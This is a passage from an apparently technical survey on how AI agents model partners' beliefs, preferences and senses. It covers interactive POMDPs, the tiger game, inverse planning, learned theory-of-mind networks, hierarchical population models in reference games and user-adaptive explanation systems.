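A defender of Critch's rule could treat probabilities like tastes, in line with Morris's objection to the common prior. The oil bet would then be no more suspect than the fruit trade. Gilboa and colleagues accept that this view is coherent, but observe that people ask experts for probabilities and not for advice on what to like. The view also fits badly with Critch's rule, which favors principals whose probabilities better predicted what happened.

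A more promising reply is that although the cake bet does not dominate the even split, the split does not dominate the bet either, because both principals prefer the bet. The objection removes one argument for betting but gives no reason to overrule two people who want to bet and know that they disagree. Critch thinks their preferences matter because each side might otherwise build its own system. He has in mind countries that would race to build powerful AI and neglect safety. Two principals who each expect 27 from a joint system have more reason to share it than two who expect 20. But if the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing and has a strong reason to break the agreement. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the benefits depend on the principals upholding the contract after its bets are settled.

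The defender can also say that much of what the rule does is not betting. Suppose two farmers jointly own a harvest and want the same thing, but trust different weather models. Since U₁ = U₂, the recursion describes an ordinary Bayesian agent whose prior is the weighted mixture of theirs, and shifting weight only means relying more on the model that has forecast better. Any change that both farmers prefer by their own beliefs is also better under that mixture, so the change passes the no-betting test. The objection therefore applies only where interests conflict and one principal's better forecast reduces the other's influence. Principals who knowingly accepted that risk have little to complain about, but bad forecasting is a poor reason to give less weight to the interests of people who never agreed to it, such as the members of the public whom a government system serves.

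Even with willing principals, the agent needs to know what probability each of them assigned to every observation it receives, which includes their beliefs about its sensors. Critch leaves open how the agent could learn this, and warns that principals may have an incentive to misreport their beliefs.

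## The view that an agent should model each other mind

Critch's robot can weigh Alice's forecasts against Bob's only if it knows what each of them expected its sensors to show. An agent can try to learn such things by building a partner model, which is an estimate of another agent's beliefs, preferences and perception, for everyone it deals with. It uses the model to predict what the other agent will do, and then chooses its own best action. On this view, another agent's beliefs and perception are hidden facts about the world, and an agent should estimate them from evidence like any other hidden fact.

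### Interactive POMDPs

The most general mathematical form of this view is the interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) introduced in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. An ordinary POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes a single agent that acts over time without seeing the whole state of the world. It consists of the possible states, actions and observations, an observation function O, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that defines the agent's goals. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the states, updates it by Bayes' rule, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. An ordinary POMDP represents other agents only as noise in T, so a door that another agent opens is modelled as a door that sometimes opens by itself.

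An interactive POMDP includes models of the other agents' minds in the state. For an agent A that interacts with an agent B, it works as follows.

- A state is now a pair (s, m), where s is the physical state and m is a model of B.
- The model m can be B's type, in Harsanyi's sense. It then contains B's current belief, its possible actions and observations, its transition function, its observation function O_B, its reward function and how it values later rewards. A assumes that B acts optimally given all this.
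- The model can also be a mechanical rule with no beliefs in it, such as a fixed frequency for each action or a small finite-state machine.
- The transition function and A's own observation function O_A depend on what both agents do.

A cannot observe B's model directly. Nor can it change B's beliefs directly, but only by changing something that B will observe.

Because O_B is part of the model, the formalism can handle agents with different senses without new mathematics. A might assign probability 0.7 to B having a camera and 0.3 to B having only a microphone. Even agents with similar senses can differ in what they observe. *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind* (2022) gives the example of two agents in the same place, one of whom notices a sound that the other filters out.

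After each round, A updates its belief by simulating B:

1. For each pair (s, m), A works out what B would do if m were correct.
2. It uses T to find which states s′ those actions could lead to.
3. For each s′, it uses O_B to find what B may have observed. It then performs B's own Bayesian update for each of those observations, which turns m into a new model m′.
4. It weights each new pair (s′, m′) by the probability that O_A gives to what A itself observed, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

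In symbols, with o_A and o_B for the two agents' observations, a_B for B's action and a for both agents' actions together,

P(s′, m′ | o_A) ∝ Σ P(s, m) · P(a_B | m) · T(s′ | s, a) · O_A(o_A | s′, a) · O_B(o_B | s′, a).

The sum runs over all earlier pairs (s, m), all actions of B, and all observations of B that would turn m into m′.

In this formula, O_B determines what B is likely to have observed, and B also uses it to interpret those observations. The formalism therefore assumes that an agent with beliefs has a correct likelihood model of its own senses. To represent B as going deaf without knowing it, A has to either add a separate likelihood model to B's type or use a rule that maps B's observations directly to actions.

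### The tiger game

In the tiger game, a standard test problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The agent's reward is 10 for finding the prize, −100 for finding the tiger, and −1 for listening. An agent that listens hears a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85 percent of the time.

Suppose an agent plans only one step ahead and believes with probability p that the tiger is on the left. It expects 10p − 100(1 − p) from opening the right-hand door, which beats the −1 from listening only if p is above 0.9. If its hearing is correct 85 percent of the time, one growl from the left raises p from 0.5 to 0.85 and a second raises it to 0.7225/(0.7225 + 0.0225) ≈ 0.97, so it opens the door after two growls. An agent whose hearing is correct only 65 percent of the time needs four, because it reaches 0.78 after two growls, 0.865 after three and 0.922 after four.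 If growls come from both sides, one side must lead by two for the first agent and by four for the second.

In the version for two agents, A and B face the same tiger, but each has its own payoffs. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and earlier growls no longer indicate where it is, so A needs to know when B will open one. A door usually creaks when it opens. A hears no creak 5 percent of the time when B opens a door and 90 percent of the time when B listens.

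Suppose A knows that B starts with no information and hears correctly 85 percent of the time. Both listen, and A hears a growl from the left. A does not know what B heard, so its new belief covers four cases:

| | B now gives left 0.85 | B now gives left 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger on the left | 0.7225 | 0.1275 |
| Tiger on the right | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |

A therefore assigns a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being on the left and 0.745 to B also thinking that left is more likely. If B's hearing were 65 percent accurate, the second probability would be 0.605.

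Tracking B's beliefs like this helps A over several rounds. In a three-round game that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi solved, A could predict after one round that B would listen again with a probability of about 0.97. An agent that treats B as noise keeps that probability at 0.8 throughout and has a lower expected total payoff.

The example assumes that A knows how well B hears. Suppose instead that A hears correctly 85 percent of the time and B only 65 percent, but A wrongly assumes that B hears as well as it does. This is projection, which means filling gaps in a partner model with one's own characteristics. After two rounds of listening, A expects B to open a door with a probability of 0.745, the chance that two growls agree at 85 percent accuracy. In fact, B is certain to listen again. If A's own growls conflicted, A also listens again. If it then hears no creak, it becomes 86 percent sure that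 B's two growls conflicted. The true probability is still 45.5 percent, because B would have listened again whether or not its growls conflicted.

The opposite mistake is worse. Let A have poor hearing and B good hearing, and let A again assume that they hear equally well. A hears four growls from the left, becomes 92 percent confident that the tiger is there, and opens the right door, expecting a payoff of about 1.5. But suppose the first two growls B heard came from the same side, so B opened a door in the third round and the tiger moved. A was certain that B was still listening, so it dismissed the creak as a false alarm. Only the last two growls A heard are evidence of the tiger's new position, so A should be 78 percent confident, and its expected payoff is about −15.

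An agent can avoid this by treating B's hearing as uncertain. Suppose A hears well, assigns a probability of 0.5 to each level of B's hearing, and listens for a third time. A's probability that B hears poorly rises to 0.77 if A hears no creak, and its probability that B hears well rises to 0.88 if A hears one.

### Depth and cost

B may also be modelling A, and its model of A may contain A's model of B, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut off this regress at a chosen level. An agent at level 0 treats everyone else as noise. An agent at level 1 models others as level-0 agents, and an agent at any higher level models them as agents of lower levels than its own.

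Economists call a similar scheme level-k reasoning. Suppose each player in a large group names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players choose at random, so their average is about 50. A level-1 player expects the others to average 50 and says 33. A level-2 player expects the others to say 33 and says 22. A player who keeps reasoning this way without a cut-off ends up at 0, and loses if the others stopped after a step or two.

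The right depth of modelling depends on how deeply the other agents reason, so more depth is not always better. Modelling them more deeply also does not always prevent errors. An agent at any finite level can fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent, and an agent with no limit would have to model an opponent that is modelling it, which leads to contradictions like those behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

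*NestRL* (2026), a training method for AI systems that work with people, builds the levels one at a time. It trains the policy at each level with several fixed partners from the level below. The policy must infer which partner it has from their interaction so far. A neural network compresses that history into a short summary, which replaces the explicit belief update.

Each level multiplies the work. If A considers M models of B at each level, solving an interactive POMDP at level l means solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models, that is 10 at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. Even a single POMDP can be very hard to solve. Adding agents also multiplies the work, because the state must include a model of each one. With twenty partners and ten possible models of each, there are 10²⁰ combinations.

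*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009) reduces the computation by sampling. Its method represents A's belief by a limited number of randomly drawn pairs, each a possible state and a model of B. It simulates B in each pair and keeps more copies of the pairs that fit A's observations, which concentrates the computation on the more likely possibilities. But each sampled model of B contains samples of its own, so the total still grows exponentially with the number of levels. With 100 samples at every level, two levels need 10,000 samples and three need a million.

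Amortised inference trains a neural network in advance to suggest which hypotheses are worth checking. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (Jha, Le and colleagues, 2023) tests it on a game in which Alice wants to put two particular blocks, out of ten on a grid, next to each other. Bob wants either to help or to hinder her, but does not know which two blocks she wants. To work out what Bob wants, an observer must infer what Bob thinks Alice wants. Alice has 45 possible goals and Bob has two, which makes 90 combinations. The method was about as accurate as an exact calculation after checking only six of them. The network's own best guess about Alice's goal was right only about 17 percent of the time, but this was enough because the method then tested each suggestion by simulating the players.

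Sampling and amortised inference reduce the number of models at each level, but the total still grows exponentially with depth. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) avoids this growth by not modelling nested beliefs. It represents all the agents' beliefs together as one point in a low-dimensional space and tracks how that point moves. This suits problems with many agents, but it could not represent Bob's belief about what Alice wants separately from what she actually wants.

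### Inverse planning

A planner works forwards from beliefs and preferences to actions. Inverse planning works backwards, from the actions an agent took to the beliefs and preferences that would make them sensible. The cognitive scientist Chris Baker and his colleagues developed this idea into an account of how people understand each other, called Bayesian theory of mind. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes it as inverting a POMDP, including the observation function. In symbols,

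P(beliefs, preferences, senses | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, preferences, senses) × P(beliefs, preferences, senses).

Suppose a pedestrian reaches a junction on the way to either a café or a library, and an observer thinks both equally likely. Turning left leads to a corner four blocks from the café and six from the library, while turning right leads to one six blocks from the café and four from the library. People usually take the shorter route, but not always. This is often modelled by making the probability of a step proportional to exp(−βd), where d is the distance remaining after the step and a higher β means people choose the shorter route more reliably. With β = 1, someone going to the café turns left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88, and someone going to the library turns left with probability 0.12. If the pedestrian turns left, the observer's probability for the café therefore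 rises from 0.5 to 0.88.

The method needs few observations, and its conclusions are explicit. The observer can ask, for example, where the pedestrian would go if the café were closed. But someone has to specify in advance how people move, what they might want and how reliably they pursue it, and the conclusions are less accurate when real behaviour does not fit these assumptions.

Inverse reinforcement learning, a closely related method, usually infers only preferences. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest published application. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off things like traffic, distance and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. So inference from behaviour can be useful at this scale, at least where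 people's beliefs matter less than their preferences.

### Learned models of individual agents

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) replaced the hand-written planner with a neural network called ToMnet. One part of the network summarises how an agent behaved in past episodes, another summarises what the agent has done in the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict the agent's next action.

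In one experiment, the observed agents moved around a grid and differed in their senses as well as their preferences. Some were blind and perceived only their own last action and reward. Others saw a five-by-five window around them but had no memory, and a third group had both sight and memory. ToMnet trained on 120 agents and then had to predict the behavior of 120 new ones, without information about what any of them could see. After five episodes of a new agent's behavior, it correctly predicted that blind agents would walk until they hit a wall and that agents with memory would explore. It also separated the agents without memory into those that followed walls on the left and those that followed walls on the right, a difference the researchers had not known about.

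ToMnet also learned to predict how agents act on false beliefs. Objects in the grid sometimes swapped places, and an agent could see a swap only if it happened inside the agent's window. ToMnet predicted that an agent that had missed the swap would head for the object's old location. These were small artificial worlds, and ToMnet observed everything in them. Its predictions were also best when new agents resembled the ones it had trained on, so what it can learn about an individual depends on the population in its training data.

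Later methods differ mainly in what they take a mind to consist of. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much everyday behaviour follows scripts, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing, and that an observer can predict it without inferring anyone's beliefs. Its method, ROTE, asks a language model to write many short Python programs that could have produced the behaviour seen so far. It then weights the programs by Bayes' rule, allowing for some random error. For example, with six possible actions and an error rate of 10 percent, a program's weight is multiplied by 0.9 for each correct prediction and by 0.02 for each wrong one. A single wrong prediction therefore makes a program 45 times less likely relative to a program that predicted correctly.

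In a grid world, ROTE predicted both scripted agents and human players better than imitation learning, direct questions to a language model, or a form of inverse planning that uses language models. Overall it was about as accurate as people asked to make the same predictions. It beat them on repetitive patterns, but people were better at recognising goals such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE is slow to write its programs, but can then run them for as many future steps as needed with little computation. The programs still worked, though less accurately, when the same agent moved to a different map. ROTE predicts actions rather than beliefs. A program can reproduce what an agent does without showing why, so it may be a poor guide to what the agent would do with better information or different sensors.

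*MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) has each agent learn about other minds from its own. The agent first learns to infer the goals and beliefs behind its own actions, checking whether they would produce the same actions again. It then applies what it has learned to the actions of others. MetaMind won more often than the best competing method in nine of 13 cooperative battles from the video game StarCraft, although that competitor could pool the agents' information during training. In a harder test, the researchers replaced one member of a trained team with an agent from a different training run and allowed a little further training. MetaMind's typical win rate was 62.7 percent, compared with 25.9 percent for the same competitor.

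This method is projection by design, and a proof by Wang and colleagues indicates when it should work. An agent will correctly identify another's goal if the mismatch between the two agents is less than half the margin by which behaviour for that goal differs from behaviour for any other. The mismatch includes differences in the beliefs they form, how they expect the world to develop, and how they act on their beliefs. A partner with different senses will often form different beliefs, which increases the mismatch and therefore the observation time needed. The swapped team members came from separate training runs but played the same game, so the test shows that MetaMind can handle unfamiliar habits, not that it can handle unfamiliar senses.

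*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) combines a neural network with the explicit beliefs and preferences of inverse planning. Its simulated pedestrians choose among 24 destinations in six categories, and some wrongly believe that certain destinations are closed. The network estimates each pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, and must predict the destination from those estimates and the path so far. A user can therefore change an estimated belief or preference and see how the prediction changes.

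After half of the path, the network predicted the right destination 36 percent of the time. An inverse planner that was given information about how the pedestrians move was right 35 percent of the time, but it was much more accurate than the network after the whole path. When the pedestrians had combinations of false beliefs that were new to the network, it was right 52 percent of the time after the whole path, compared with 44 percent for a similar network that did not have to route its prediction through the estimates.

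The network's predictions responded much more to preferences than to beliefs. Replacing a pedestrian's estimated preferences with a preference for another category raised that category's probability by 15 to 34 percentage points, depending on how the new preferences were written. Changing the belief estimate so that the pedestrian believed the actual destination was closed lowered that destination's probability by only 1.5 points. Removing the belief estimate barely changed accuracy. One reason is that each pedestrian had at most five false beliefs, which gave the network little to learn from.

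The network's main evidence that a pedestrian has a false belief is that they have stopped going to a place they used to visit. This is good evidence in this simulation because the pedestrians' preferences never change, but a real person may have stopped going to a café because they grew tired of it.

### The identifiability problem

The same behaviour can come from an unusual belief, an unusual preference or a poor sensor. Suppose A watches three partners each play the tiger game alone, and sees what they do but not what they hear.

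| Partner | Actual hearing | Hearing it believes it has | Payoff for finding the tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard of hearing | 65% | 65% | −100 |
| Self-doubting | 85% | 65% | −100 |
| Fearful | 85% | 85% | −5,000 |

All three open a door only after hearing four more growls from one side than from the other. The fearful partner needs to be 99.8 percent sure, and at 85 percent accuracy it reaches that level only with a lead of four growls.

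Over many games, A can identify the partner that is hard of hearing, because that partner listens about 11 times before it opens a door and finds the tiger in 8 percent of games. The self-doubting and fearful partners listen about six times and almost never find the tiger. A cannot tell these two apart however many games it watches, because they hear equally well and follow the same rule.

A does not have to tell the self-doubting partner from the fearful one if it only needs to predict what they will do in this game. The difference matters if the game changes or if A wants to help. If the self-doubting partner learned that its hearing is better than it thinks, it would open doors sooner, but the same news would not change what the fearful partner does.

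People face the same ambiguity. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), participants saw an agent choose between places to eat and explained its choice in writing. Some cited the agent's preferences and others its false beliefs. The paper's model also ranked both explanations above a third, that the agent had failed to stick to its own plans.

A can tell the two remaining partners apart with an informative probe, a situation in which the competing explanations predict different behaviour. If A replaces the tiger with a fine that both partners value at −100, the fearful partner will open a door when one side leads by two growls, while the self-doubting one will still wait for a lead of four. More generally, Rawat and Rust report that many reward functions fit the same behaviour in a single environment, including a constant reward, which makes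 every action optimal. Observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify what it wants.

Such results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its preferences into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) showed that without this assumption, watching the agent in more tasks may not help. An agent that always finds the prize may want it and choose well, or it may want the tiger and choose badly every time. Both explanations fit its behavior in every environment, and preferring the simpler one does not reliably identify which is right. An observer that tries to help based on the wrong explanation can do almost unlimited harm.

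This is less alarming in practice than it sounds, because observers have reasons to think that most agents pursue what they want with some competence. But those reasons must come from evidence other than the behaviour being explained. Doering and colleagues could train their network on beliefs and preferences only because they had created the pedestrians and knew both, and they do not claim that behaviour alone would reveal them. For real people, they suggest natural experiments. For example, if travellers change their routes just after a station closure is announced, a change in belief explains this much better than a change in taste.

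An agent that meets a stranger only once may have no chance to run a probe or wait for a natural experiment. It can still keep both explanations in its partner model and choose an action that does reasonably well under either. However, if both explanations predict the same behaviour, observing that behaviour does not change their relative probability under Bayes' rule. Whether A should think a cautious partner is more likely to be fearful or self-doubting then depends entirely on what A believed about such partners before they met.

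## The view that an agent should model the population, then the partner

An agent's first beliefs about a stranger can come from the agents it has already met. If nine out of ten cautious players that A got to know in the tiger game were fearful rather than self-doubting, 0.9 is a sensible starting probability that the next cautious player is fearful. On this view, an agent should learn the type distribution, which is how common each type is in the population, then start every meeting from that distribution and update on what the partner does. Statisticians call this hierarchical inference because the agent estimates both the partner's type and the type distribution.

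### A listener who may be colour-blind

Suppose a speaker plays a reference game, describing a target that a listener must pick out from alternatives. In this population, 8 percent of listeners are colour-blind. When the speaker uses a colour word, they pick correctly half the time, and the other listeners pick correctly 95 percent of the time. A colour-blind listener is therefore ten times as likely to fail as any other, and Bayes' rule gives the following.

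| The listener has | Weight for colour-blind | Weight for not colour-blind | Probability of colour-blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| done nothing yet | 0.08 | 0.92 | 8% |
| failed once | 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04 | 0.92 × 0.05 = 0.046 | 47% |
| failed twice | 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 | 0.046 × 0.05 = 0.0023 | 90% |

Suppose also that a shape word works 85 percent of the time with every listener. If the listener is colour-blind with probability p, a colour word works with probability 0.95 − 0.45p, which beats the shape word only if p is below about 0.22. The speaker should start with a colour word, which works 91 percent of the time with a stranger, and switch to shape words after a single failure. A speaker that knew nothing about the population and gave colour-blindness a probability of 0.5 would start with the shape word and do worse on average.

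The speaker has to learn the 8 percent figure from earlier listeners, usually without knowing for certain which of them were colour-blind. It can count each one as a fraction of a colour-blind listener. A listener who failed twice and left counts as 0.9, and one who succeeded once counts as 0.04. But these fractions depend on the speaker's estimate of the proportion, so the speaker must recalculate them whenever that estimate changes.

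### Word meanings for partners and populations

Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, apply this method to language. They want to explain how strangers can understand each other at once while friends use words in ways that no outsider would follow. In their model, Θ describes how people in the population use words, φ_k describes how partner k uses them, and D_k is what the agent has seen partner k say and do. Bayes' rule gives

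P(φ_k, Θ | D_k) ∝ P(D_k | φ_k) · P(φ_k | Θ) · P(Θ).

The first factor is how well a given set of meanings explains the partner's behaviour. The second is how common those meanings are in a population described by Θ, and the third is the agent's prior over such populations. Averaging over Θ gives the agent's model of this partner:

P(φ_k | D_k) = ∫ P(φ_k, Θ | D_k) dΘ.

To update its model of the population, the agent instead averages over the meanings φ of all its past partners, given all their data D:

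P(Θ | D) = ∫ P(φ, Θ | D) dφ.

The result is the prior for the next stranger.

An earlier version of the model, in *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* (Hawkins, Goodman and colleagues, 2020), shows how much carries over from one partner to the next. Each pair of a word and an object has a number for how well the word fits the object. The population's number has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and each partner's number varies around the population's with variance 1. If the agent learns that its first partner's number is exactly 2, it should expect 1 from the second, because the 2 may be a quirk of the first. If the second partner's number is also 2, it should expect 1.33 from the third. After n such partners, it should expect 2n/(n + 1) from the next. An agent that kept its partners entirely separate, which statisticians call no pooling, would expect 0 every time.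 One that treated them all as the same person, called complete pooling, would expect 2 after the first. The hierarchical model falls between these and is called partial pooling.

The agent chooses its words by weighing how informative they are against how long they are. If it wants to refer to object o, the utility of saying u is

(1 − w) log L(o | u, φ_k) − w c(u).

Here L is the probability that a listener with meanings φ_k would pick o, c(u) is the cost of the utterance, and w is the weight on that cost. The agent averages this utility over its beliefs about φ_k and is more likely to choose utterances with higher averages.

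This explains why people give strangers long descriptions. Suppose there are two objects, and the speaker is 55 percent sure that the listener takes each of two words to refer to the target. One word alone has a 45 percent chance of pointing to the wrong object. Two words together point to the wrong object only if the listener misreads both, which has a probability of 0.45² ≈ 0.20. About half the time the words contradict each other and the listener guesses. Because the utility depends on the logarithm of L, confidently misleading a listener lowers it far more than telling them nothing, so the second word is worth adding even though it makes the description longer. After a few successes, the speaker is sure enough of one word to drop the other.

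### How people adapt to a series of partners

Psychologists had already seen part of this pattern. In a typical reference game with abstract figures, a speaker may begin with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and end up saying "martini". In a 1992 experiment, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark replaced the listener after six rounds, and speakers went back to long descriptions. Complete pooling, which treats all partners as the same, can't explain that. But if people started from scratch with every partner, it would be hard to explain how a community forms a convention, a shared way of speaking that works because others follow it too.

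Hawkins and colleagues tested what happens when people communicate with several partners in turn. They put 92 people recruited online into 23 groups of four. Members of a group described the same four abstract figures to each other in a chat window. Each person played 16 rounds with each of the other three members in turn, and an avatar showed when the partner had changed. Partners took turns as speaker and listener, and after every round both saw whether the listener had picked the right figure.

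The descriptions changed in the three ways that partial pooling predicts:

- With the same partner, they became about 17 percent shorter at each repetition.
- When the partner changed, they became about 54 percent longer.
- The first description that people gave a new partner was about 18 percent shorter than the first one they had given the partner before.

These percentages are converted from changes in log length, assuming natural logarithms. A model with complete pooling fails to predict the second change, and a model with no pooling fails to predict the third. Listeners showed the same pattern in the 2020 paper by Hawkins and colleagues. Their odds of a correct choice roughly doubled with each repetition and fell by about four fifths when the partner changed, though that drop was only just statistically significant. From the first meeting with one partner to the first meeting with the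 next, the odds rose by about three quarters.

Within each group, people who were not currently playing together also increasingly used the same words for a figure. In simulations of complete pooling, agreement between current partners fell from 99 to 85 percent at the first change of partner, because each partner brought habits from the previous game. The human players showed no such drop.

Practice might explain some of this, since people may get better at describing the figures, which would shorten their first descriptions even if they carried over nothing about what words mean to others. The best evidence against this is that different groups settled on different words, as one would expect if people were learning from their own group. The groups were also tiny, so the experiment doesn't show how well people estimate a large and varied population.

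### Corona, Alaniz and Akata's reference game

Corona, Alaniz and Akata (2019) gave an early statement of the same problem for AI in *Modeling Conceptual Understanding in Image Reference Games*. They were interested in systems that explain their decisions to many users. Such a system can't observe what a user understands, and its cameras may not detect what human eyes can.

1. The speaker and the listener see the same two pictures. The speaker names one attribute, such as "black wing", to identify the target.
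2. A vision network gives each picture a score between 0 and 1 for every attribute. The listener compares the two scores for the attribute that the speaker named. If the difference is below the listener's threshold for that attribute, the listener guesses at random. Otherwise it picks the picture with the higher score with probability p, and guesses at random the rest of the time.
3. The speaker learns whether the listener was right. A neural network with a memory combines this result with what happened in earlier games into a list of numbers, the listener embedding.
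4. A second network uses the embedding and the speaker's own scores for the next two pictures to estimate how well each attribute would work.

A listener has a low threshold and p = 1 for each attribute it understands, and a high threshold and a lower p for each one it misunderstands. The population had 25 clusters of 100 listeners each, and each cluster had its own probability of understanding each attribute. One failure could therefore give the speaker information about other attributes. For example, a listener who fails on "orange legs" may also fail on "brown back". In the tests, the speaker met new listeners from the same clusters. The trained networks thus held its knowledge of the population, and the embedding was the speaker's model of its partner.

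Before each test, the speaker played practice games with the listener. Corona and colleagues compared two main ways of using these games. A greedy speaker usually names the attribute it expects to work best, but occasionally picks one at random. An active speaker uses a separate policy that is rewarded during training for choosing attributes whose results make the speaker's later estimates more accurate. This is a form of probing, because the speaker may choose an attribute to learn from the listener's response rather than to succeed in that game.

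On photographs of animals, birds and scenes, both speakers needed no more than 20 games to identify the attributes that a listener misunderstood. A speaker that practised with random attributes took at least five times as long, and a speaker without the embedding did worse in every case. The researchers also sorted about 50,000 embeddings into 25 groups, which matched the true clusters much better than chance. The speaker had therefore learned which kinds of listener exist as well as which words to avoid.

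Corona and colleagues also trained a greedy speaker on a population in which one cluster was colour-blind. With the colour-blind listeners, it first described birds by their brown backs or rufous bellies. By the tenth game it sometimes mentioned a spotted belly instead of orange legs, even though the leg colour distinguished the two birds better. After 100 games it almost always named shapes or patterns.

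The active speaker did no better than the greedy one, perhaps because the greedy speaker's occasional random choices already gave it enough information. A speaker that always chose the word it thought best could do much worse. Suppose that, in the earlier example, 30 percent of listeners were colour-blind instead of 8 percent. A colour word would then work 81.5 percent of the time with a stranger, and the shape word 85 percent. This speaker would use only shape words and never find out who could see colours. Opening with a colour word lowers the chance of success in the first game by 3.5 percentage points, but it raises the expected total number of successes if at least two more games follow, because the speaker can keep using colour words with listeners who succeed.

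Performance dropped sharply when the speaker and the listeners used different vision networks. The greedy speaker still beat one that chose attributes at random, and it still improved with practice on the animal photographs. Performance probably dropped because failures became ambiguous. A listener may not understand "striped", or its network may have found no stripes in that picture. The speaker judges the picture only by its own network's scores, so it projects its own perception onto the listener. Some researchers avoid this problem by training agents with different senses to build a code together.

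The experiment leaves out much of what makes real listeners difficult. All the listeners were simulated and had only two levels of understanding. They received the speaker's words without error and played by the same rules, so the speaker only had to diagnose lack of understanding. A real person who picks the wrong bird may instead have misread the word or not been paying attention. The test of different perception was also narrow. All the listeners shared one vision network, which was unfamiliar to the speaker, so the speaker never had to work out which kind of perception a new listener had.

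### Systems that adapt explanations to the user

In 2025 and 2026 researchers began to test similar ideas with real users, mostly in chatbots that adjust an explanation to what the user knows. *Clarify User Expertise* (Cao and Huang, 2026) presents a system that asks the user an average of 1.2 questions, classifies the user's expertise on a five-level scale from novice to expert, and answers accordingly. The system learned what to ask by practising on simulated users. The researchers controlled what each simulated user knew by hiding parts of a map of the concepts needed to understand the answer.

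The system correctly identified the user's level of expertise 77 to 87 percent of the time with simulated users and 56 to 77 percent with people, depending on the language model and the set of questions. Methods that didn't ask anything scored between 16 and 22 percent, about as well as guessing. This comparison favours the system because the wording of a query carried no information about the user's level. The queries came from standard test sets, and the researchers assigned each participant a level to play. People acting as novices may also be easier to recognise than real novices.

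*ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) estimates users' expertise from what they write and how they type it. People tend to type technical terms faster and more evenly in fields they know well. Forty students asked a chatbot 1,270 questions about chemistry, computing and business and rated their own expertise on each from 1 to 5. Given ten earlier questions from the same person, with that person's ratings, the system's estimates were off by 0.40 on average, compared with 1.16 for the best earlier method. With those examples but without the typing data, the error was 0.49, so most of the improvement didn't come from the typing data.

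In these data, an agent could also gain a lot from knowing only the type distribution. Users rated themselves as novices on 651 of the 1,270 questions. A system that always answered "novice" would have been off by about 0.95 on average, better than any of the earlier methods Park and colleagues tested.

Adapting the answers raised average satisfaction from 3.71 to 4.36 out of 5 when the chatbot had users' self-ratings. In a follow-up with 16 of the students, answers based on the system's own estimates scored 3.98, almost the same as the 4.01 for answers based on self-ratings, while unadapted answers scored 3.59. These scores don't measure understanding, however, and a user may like a simple answer that leaves out something they needed.

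Some systems draw only on the population. The system in *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (Gonzalez Penuela and Arias-Russi, 2025) describes pictures for people who can't see them well. It finds similar pictures that earlier users asked about and uses their questions to predict what the new user will want to know, such as the amount of sodium in a packaged food. The descriptions answered the user's actual question in 70 of 92 cases, but human judges preferred them to ordinary descriptions in only 50, which could easily be chance. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) trains a speaker in reference games with a general model of listeners, which estimates where people would look as they search for the target. The speaker learned to give much better descriptions from the estimated search than from the outcome alone. A listener's gaze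 can show which word misled them, while a wrong choice shows only that the description failed.

Other systems draw mainly on the individual. A system in *Mind the Prompt* (2026) explains automated plans to a user. It treats the user's state of mind as the hidden state of a POMDP and chooses the level of detail, tone and format the user is most likely to accept. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent works with an unfamiliar teammate and updates its beliefs about what the teammate is currently doing. Its prior comes from counts of what that teammate has done in the same episode, with a little probability left over for everything else. The agent doesn't carry over what it learned from earlier teammates.

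Training with many partners can teach an agent to model both the population and the individual partner without either model being specified explicitly. In *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), an agent trains with partners drawn at random from a population and must then work with new ones, much like Corona and colleagues' speaker. But tracking an individual's knowledge during a conversation remains difficult. *I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026), a study of shopping assistants, leaves real-time assessment of the user to future work, and *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (2026) lists among its open questions how to build and update a model of the audience.

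### Counting types instead of individuals

Even with a good prior, modeling every member of a crowd separately is impractical. An agent can avoid much of this work if the outcome depends only on how many others of each type take each action, not on which ones do. Sonu, Chen and Doshi (2015) built this property, called anonymity, into interactive POMDPs in *Individual Planning in Agent Populations*. In their example, the police must decide which of three protest sites to send troops to. The outcome at each site depends on how many peaceful and how many disruptive protestors go there, whoever they are.

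If 50 protestors each have four possible actions, there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. But if the police count only how many protestors take each action, there are 23,426 possibilities. If half the protestors are peaceful and half disruptive, and the police count the two types separately, there are 3,276², or about 10.7 million.

The police can work out how likely each possible number of protestors is by adding one protestor at a time. Suppose three protestors have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 of coming to a site.

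| Protestors considered | None come | One comes | Two come | Three come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | – |
| First two | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | – |
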